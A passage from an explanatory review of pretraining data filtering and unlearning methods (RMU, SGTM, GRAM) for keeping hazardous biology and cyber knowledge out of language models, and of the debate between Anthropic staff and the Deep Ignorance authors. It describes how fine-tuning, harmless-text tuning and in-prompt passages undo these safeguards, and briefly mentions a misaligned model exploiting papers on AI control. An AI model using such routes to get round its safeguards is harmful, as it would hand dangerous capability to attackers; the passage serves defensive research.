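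Glarou and Jaggi measured that last benefit by applying RMU to models already trained with a document filter. Depending on model size, these models needed 1.34 to 1.47 times as many fine-tuning tokens to recover as models that were only filtered. The extra protection looked much greater before fine-tuning. At about a billion parameters, loss on medical exam answers was 4.69 above the unfiltered model's with both safeguards, compared with 1.27 with the filter alone. The combination also did more damage to biology performance, raising loss by 1.13 instead of 0.44.

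Unlearning gives the filtered model useful extra protection against people who can only write prompts, but not much against people who can fine-tune it. This makes sense if RMU mostly hides knowledge. The filtered model still knows some medicine from text the filter missed, and RMU hides that knowledge until fine-tuning recovers it.

Glarou and Jaggi found that suppressing medicine during pretraining worked much better than RMU with the same number of medical tokens. They trained on filtered text, but after every 50 steps they took one gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents, changing the weights to make medical text less probable. Gradient ascent is a simple unlearning method that often damages a finished model's general abilities. It did limited damage during pretraining, perhaps because ordinary training kept reinforcing the model's predictions on other text.

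The suppressed models had a 20-fold advantage over filtering alone at a billion parameters, but only about a threefold advantage at 113 million. The largest suppressed model also lost less biology knowledge than the one treated with RMU (0.59 compared with 1.13). At 113 million parameters, suppression also worked without a filter, but combining the two preserved general ability better for the same resistance.

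The 20-fold figure may exaggerate the benefit because it is based on loss on medical articles. When the researchers continued the attack, a model trained with token removal answered medical exam questions as badly as the suppressed one. But the contrast with RMU suggests that the timing of unlearning matters as well as the method. Knowledge seems harder to restore in a model that was discouraged from learning a subject throughout pretraining than in one that learned it freely and had the knowledge hidden later.

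### Gradient routing

Gradient routing is another method used during pretraining. The developer keeps the hazardous text in the corpus but makes the model store what it learns from that text in a separate group of weights, and deletes those weights after training. Cloud and colleagues proposed the idea in 2024, and Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM).

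In their Wikipedia model, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads in each layer, which combine information from different tokens, and 64 of 4,096 units in the part of the layer that processes each token separately. How the model trains on an article depends on its label:

- **Labelled as biology.** The whole model processes the article, but only the reserved weights change.
- **Labelled as something else.** The reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
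- **Unlabelled.** The whole model processes the article and all the weights can change.

Shilov and colleagues treated 90% of the non-biology articles as unlabelled, because some of them probably contained biology that had not been labelled. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text also mainly changes those weights. Researchers call this absorption.

The experiment with English and Spanish stories measured absorption by leaving 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model knew roughly as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model, compared with all of it under ordinary filtering. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This trend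 is promising, but it covers only very small models.

On Wikipedia, SGTM removed more biology than either document filter at the same loss on other subjects. It slowed learning of general knowledge by about 5% to 6%, measured in compute. Restoring biology took 92 million tokens, the same as for the stricter filter and about seven times as many as for RMU. To check whether this resistance to relearning came from the model being slightly worse in general, the researchers compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early so that general loss matched. The later part of SGTM's recovery looked like that of the model trained with the weaker filter, so SGTM seems about as durable as filtering.

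### GRAM: several versions from one training run

A developer might want to offer virology knowledge to approved vaccine researchers, cybersecurity knowledge to approved security teams, and neither to the public. Filtering would require a separate training run for each version of the model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) get all the versions from one run using a gradient routing method they call gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

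GRAM adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. On virology text, the core model and the virology module are both active. The module always learns from the text, while the core learns from it only some of the time (half in the main experiment). On general text, the core always learns, and training occasionally switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with it. After training, the developer can switch on any combination of modules, or delete them all before releasing the weights.

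Choosing how much of the restricted text updates the core involves a trade-off. In a small experiment, always updating the core on this text improved the model's performance on general text and on the subjects it was meant to keep, but left it with far more knowledge of the removed subjects. Never updating the core on this text had the opposite effect.

Roland and colleagues measure the results with a compute ratio, based on the training of an ordinary model on all the data:

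compute ratio = s(loss of the tested model) / s(final loss of the ordinary model)

Here s is the training step at which the ordinary model reached a given loss. Suppose the ordinary model trained for 100,000 steps, and the tested model's loss on virology equals the ordinary model's loss at step 60,000. The compute ratio for virology is then 0.60. Ideally, the ratio is at least 1 for subjects the tested model should keep and 0 for subjects it should lose.

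This is roughly the inverse of Rathi and Radford's compute slowdown, so a ratio of 0.60 corresponds to a slowdown of about 1.7. That is far below their 30-fold and 7,000-fold figures, but the tests are very different. Roland and colleagues measured loss on whole documents, including everyday words, while Rathi and Radford measured it only on medical tokens. Each restricted subject made up only 0.25% of the training data in the main GRAM experiment, so even the ordinary model had limited material to learn from.

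Their most detailed figures come from a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with four story topics standing in for restricted subjects. The table includes MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly on the text it is meant to forget. It also includes a simpler alternative to GRAM that trains a core model on filtered text, then one adapter for each restricted topic.

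| Method | General stories | Topics to keep | Topics to remove | Topics to remove, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Filtering plus adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The difference between GRAM and filtering is within the margins of error. MaxEnt removed less knowledge to begin with, and a small amount of fine-tuning restored almost all of what it had removed.

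Roland and colleagues found a similar pattern in models with 800 million parameters trained on realistic text. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM and the adapters both came close to filtering, and fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. Producing five versions of the model took five training runs with filtering and one with GRAM. When the researchers switched on all four modules at once, GRAM did as well on virology as with the virology module alone, but the adapters interfered with one another.

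GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both methods left larger models further behind on the removed subjects. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at each of the two largest sizes. They attribute one inconsistent result at 5 billion parameters to their choice of settings.

The fine-tuning test was also much weaker than the one O'Brien and colleagues used. It trained repeatedly on about half a million tokens of text from each removed subject, while theirs used 305 million tokens of biothreat proxy text. The amount stayed fixed as the models grew, so it became a smaller share of their training data, which could explain some of the larger models' apparent resistance. The results show that GRAM holds up much better than MaxEnt against a limited attacker, but not how it would hold up against a long attack.

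### When half the labels are missing

GRAM's advantage over filtering was clearest when Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels from the training data. The filter had to treat unlabelled text as harmless, so half of the restricted text stayed in the filtered corpus. In GRAM, unlabelled text updated the core and all the modules.

In models with 400 million parameters, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering. The researchers think absorption explains the difference, as in Shilov and colleagues' experiments, but they haven't tested this directly. They had to shrink the modules and the core to get good results when labels were missing.

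GRAM can handle missing labels more easily than wrong ones. In this experiment, unlabelled text was identified as such, so GRAM could let every module learn from it. A real classifier might confidently mark a virology paper as harmless, and GRAM would then train the core on it as general text. To benefit from absorption, a developer would have to treat uncertain text as unlabelled, much as Shilov and colleagues did. The missing labels were also spread across all four subjects, whereas a real classifier might miss a whole branch of one subject and leave that subject's module with no labelled text from it.

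For a developer with good labels who needs only one public model, filtering is simpler than GRAM and gives about the same result. GRAM is more useful when a developer serves several groups of users or has patchy labels. However, it requires changes to the model's design and training code, and Roland and colleagues expect some companies to avoid making them. Nobody yet knows whether the modules would stay separate through the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

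## Search tools and the dispute over filtering at frontier companies

A pretraining filter can keep a fact out of a model's weights, but the model can still use that fact if it appears in the prompt. Many AI assistants now have search tools that take a query from the model and add the results to its prompt. A model that never learned a subject can therefore look it up, which is one reason Anthropic staff have given for doubting that filtering can prevent misuse.

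### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with the abstracts of 1,000 papers from the collection that represents the forget domain. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions that an expert could answer without the abstract, but that a non-expert would find hard without it and trivial with it. The models answered the 1,000 questions both closed-book and open-book (with a passage containing the answer in the prompt).

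The filtered models did well when given the passage, as the unfiltered model did. They could still read English and had seen plenty of ordinary biology, and finding an answer in a paragraph requires little more.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much less able to use the passage. Because circuit breaking also affects how a model handles text in the prompt, it would probably hinder a vaccine researcher who wanted the model to summarise a virology paper.

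None of the defences held when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the open-book test. Fine-tuning weakens circuit breaking, and the passage provided in the test supplies the knowledge that the filter removed. An attacker with the right passage may need only harmless text for the fine-tuning, since that undid circuit breaking in the earlier tests.

Looking things up is easier in the open-book test than in practice. Every passage contained the answer, and Claude wrote the questions so that a non-expert could find it. A real search returns irrelevant and contradictory pages, and a hard task may depend on details that nobody has published. The test therefore shows that a filtered model can read about the missing subject, but not that it can work in that subject as well as an unfiltered model with the same search tool. On the other hand, leading models are far better at searching and combining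 what they find than the models tested, which had only 6.9 billion parameters and no training as assistants.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences available for open-weight models, but recommends combining it with other defences because filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies.

### What a model adds for someone who can search

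In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the search problem may matter less than it seems. If a model can find the information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model would add little.

This argument is good for single facts but weaker for a long project, where a model can also choose what to search for, explain what it finds and spot mistakes in a plan. In a trial described in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude Opus 4 and its research tools, with the model's safeguards removed. Graders gave the first group an average score of 25% and the second 63%.

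Both groups could search, so the model itself clearly improved the written plans. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because the groups were small, every participant's plan contained critical failures, and writing a plan is very different from carrying it out in a laboratory. The improvement of about 2.5 times was also below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as the limit of acceptable risk.

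The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from knowledge Claude acquired in training and how much came from its ability to search and reason. Filtering could remove only the knowledge. Measuring the two separately would require a trial that gave some participants a filtered model and others an unfiltered one, both with search, and nobody appears to have published such a trial.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the pretraining work on *Deep Ignorance*, has since rejected the footnote's argument. In autumn 2026 he wrote that it had relied too much on what chatbots could do in the summer of 2025. He knows how to program, but still gets a lot of help from Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock. He also worried that the paper had been too optimistic. He thinks filtering does prevent learning but is insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them or put the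 missing information in the prompt.

### Anthropic's doubts

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained in a public post why the company had looked into filtering information about chemical and biological weapons out of pretraining data and decided against relying on it. Wei wrote that filtering is attractive because a model without knowledge of a dangerous subject can't help an attacker with it, even if the attacker gets past the model's refusals or steals its weights.

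According to Wei, removing only information directly about these weapons had a relatively small effect on what the models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results, which more research might have improved. But Wei expected an effective filter to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful for science. Anthropic was unsure whether the reduction in risk would be worth that loss.

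Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more research with tools instead of relying on what they learned in training. Anthropic had also tried filtering data of this kind, apparently the material that tools bring in, but found that it didn't give enough assurance.

The finding about narrow filters conflicts with Anthropic's encouraging 2025 experiment less than it seems to. The experiment's 33% reduction was a drop of about three percentage points, which someone trying to make a model unable to help with hazardous tasks would reasonably call small.

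Anthropic's standard is also demanding, because it gave Claude Opus 4 search and research tools when testing the model's knowledge of dangerous subjects. A filter could remove a lot of memorised knowledge and still make little difference to the results of such a test.

Wei instead favours classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers, because a company can adapt them to new threats and update them when someone finds a way past them. Anthropic updated its biology classifier in the summer of 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with advice from experts, then produced new training data and retrained it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that this cut the number of blocks by about 85%. Correcting a pretraining filter that had removed too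 much would require more pretraining.

Classifiers also hinder legitimate science. Constantin reports that after the change, Claude Fable 5 still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The public therefore loses help with much of the science that Wei worried a broad filter would remove. The loss is easier to limit with a classifier, which can block one virology question and allow the next, while a model trained on filtered data may answer both badly. Anthropic can also relax a classifier for a particular user.

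Wei accepted that filtering might be worthwhile for subjects with few harmless uses, or for papers about how developers control AI systems, which a misaligned model might exploit.

### O'Brien's reply

O'Brien replied in 2026, speaking only for himself. He was glad that Wei had shared Anthropic's experience, but thought that others needed to see the experiments before changing their minds about filtering. Wei's post gave no figures, and O'Brien listed what was missing:

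- how far dangerous capabilities fell, compared with knowledge of neighbouring subjects
- whether the filter was a simple keyword list or a system with several stages
- whether Anthropic replaced the removed documents or trained on extra harmless data to repair the damage
- whether it used textbook-style questions or longer tasks written by experts
- whether it ran these exact experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones

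Whether Anthropic replaced the text it removed matters to Wei's claim that filtering makes models lose too much useful science. O'Brien said that in his team's project, replacing the removed text with extra general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. If Anthropic only deleted text, it may have overestimated that loss.

The published results from *Deep Ignorance* weakly support this. The model trained with the weak filter and replacement science text scored slightly higher on MMLU than the model trained with the strong filter and no replacement text. But the strong filter also removed more text, and the gap may be noise. A clear test would train two models with the same filter and add replacement text for only one.

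O'Brien partly agreed with Wei. He expected simple filters to struggle with precise distinctions, but thought researchers knew too little about pretraining to say how precise filtering could become. He cited his own team's encouraging results, but those concern textbook knowledge in fairly small models. Wei was discussing whether much larger models could help with difficult tasks, so both could be right.

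O'Brien also argued that developers can debate the trade-off for a model like Claude only because they have other safeguards. Open-weight models have no such safeguards. Until researchers find one that survives tampering, he said, developers of open-weight models still need ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights.

A sceptic could extend Wei's argument about tools to say that a filter seems unnecessary if a company's other safeguards work, but this is persuasive only if they work nearly all the time. Even a perfectly filtered model can look up the missing subject, so the company needs to monitor its use or train it not to help. O'Brien and colleagues expect some attacks to get past input classifiers, and a filter could then limit what the attacker gets. A filtered model would also have to search for facts that an unfiltered one remembers, and a company that runs the search tool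 can inspect or block those searches. An open-weight developer can't inspect or block them once someone has downloaded the model.

### A filtered model for most users

O'Brien also suggested a way to avoid much of the trade-off. Few people need expert knowledge of dangerous biology, and most of them are scientists whom a company could identify. The company could pretrain one model on filtered data and then make two versions of it:

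- **General model.** The company trains it as an assistant in the usual way and offers it to everyone. O'Brien thought that this version could serve more than 99% of users, and might be useful up to about the first year of a doctorate.
- **Dual-use model.** The company continues pretraining on the text that the filter removed, along with any other sensitive data, and then trains the result as an assistant. Only registered users, such as biologists, can use it.

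This should cost much less than pretraining two models from scratch. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 8% of pretraining documents. If those documents are of typical length, one pass through them would lengthen the original training by roughly a twelfth. The company would also have to turn both versions into assistants, test them and maintain them. GRAM, the gradient routing method, is designed to produce such versions from a single pretraining run.

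Because filtered knowledge is easy to restore, a company could build the dual-use version from its general model with the same kind of training that let researchers undo a filter on protein models for less than $80. This creates no new weakness as long as the company keeps both sets of weights private. If it releases the general model's weights, anyone with suitable data can try to restore the knowledge too.

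O'Brien and colleagues proposed a simpler arrangement in another footnote. A company could offer everyone the same filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge only when serving trusted users. This relies on the finding from the open-book test that a filtered model can use text it wasn't trained on. The company could update the database without retraining the model, and could withdraw a user's access at once. But the model would have only the facts in the retrieved passages, which may not replace the broader understanding it would have gained from training on the subject. Other users could also still paste in dual-use text of their own.

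Anthropic already offers different levels of access without training separate models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two have identical weights. Fable is available to everyone and has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions. Organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for access to Mythos through two verification programmes.

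One set of weights is simpler to train and maintain, and Anthropic can give a scientist more access without giving them a different model. But the public version contains all the knowledge in the vetted version. Anthropic judges that this model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Someone who got past Fable's safeguards could reach that knowledge, and someone who stole the weights wouldn't face the classifiers at all. Either attacker would get much less hazardous knowledge from O'Brien's general model, although a thief could still fine-tune it.

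### What developers say they filter

Most developers describe their filtering in a sentence or two. Anthropic's description for Claude Opus 4 mentions data cleaning and filtering in general terms but doesn't name any dangerous subject. We can't tell from the test results whether Anthropic removed material on any such subject. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than an older and less capable Claude model. Filtering could explain the lower score, but Anthropic warns that human grading made this test unreliable.

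After testing Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stricter protections. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy requires those protections unless it has determined that a model is far enough below the relevant threshold. Any filtering Anthropic did was therefore not enough to settle whether Opus 4 needed them.

OpenAI was more specific about gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. It wrote in their model card that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, reusing filters from GPT-4o. The reuse shows that OpenAI had also filtered the data for GPT-4o, whose weights it kept private.

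In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' statements about filtering, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. None gave precise details of what the developer had filtered, how it had done so, how much it had removed or how it had measured success.

Anthropic's descriptions have changed little since then. In the September 2026 system card, it writes that it used several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". Its Transparency Hub has much the same wording for Claude Sonnet 5.5. "Classification" could mean filtering out weapons knowledge, or only spam and low-quality pages.

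Some developers of open-weight models name what they removed from their training data, but it isn't always dangerous knowledge. According to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google filtered out certain personal information and other sensitive data to protect people's privacy. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the American start-up Reflection filtered duplicates, personal data and sexual content out of the data for its 501-billion-parameter model, Beam. Reflection left detecting individual kinds of harm to future work. Beam refuses or redirects an average of 88.9% of harmful requests across its safety tests, but fine-tuning can remove such refusals.

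The clearest recent example of filtering to limit a dangerous capability comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In October 2026 it announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, adds that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training corpus and from its reinforcement learning environments, where a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The company wanted to keep the model's general programming skill.

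The model scored 81% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. It failed twice as often but still did better than Moonshot's previous model. O'Brien considered the effect fairly weak.

This appears to be the only public comparison of its kind for a model near the frontier. It combines two changes, so readers can't isolate the effect of filtering the corpus. The result may also have little bearing on biology, because finding vulnerabilities depends heavily on the programming skill that Moonshot was trying to preserve. The reports don't include how much text the company removed or how quickly fine-tuning would restore the lost ability.

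Developers have a good reason to keep some details private, since a list of filter terms could show people what to look for. That reason doesn't apply to the share of text a filter removed, its error rates, or the scores of filtered and unfiltered models before and after fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that researchers still don't know which training content leads to which capabilities. Academic groups can't afford to train models of this size to find out, so the answer depends largely on what the companies publish.
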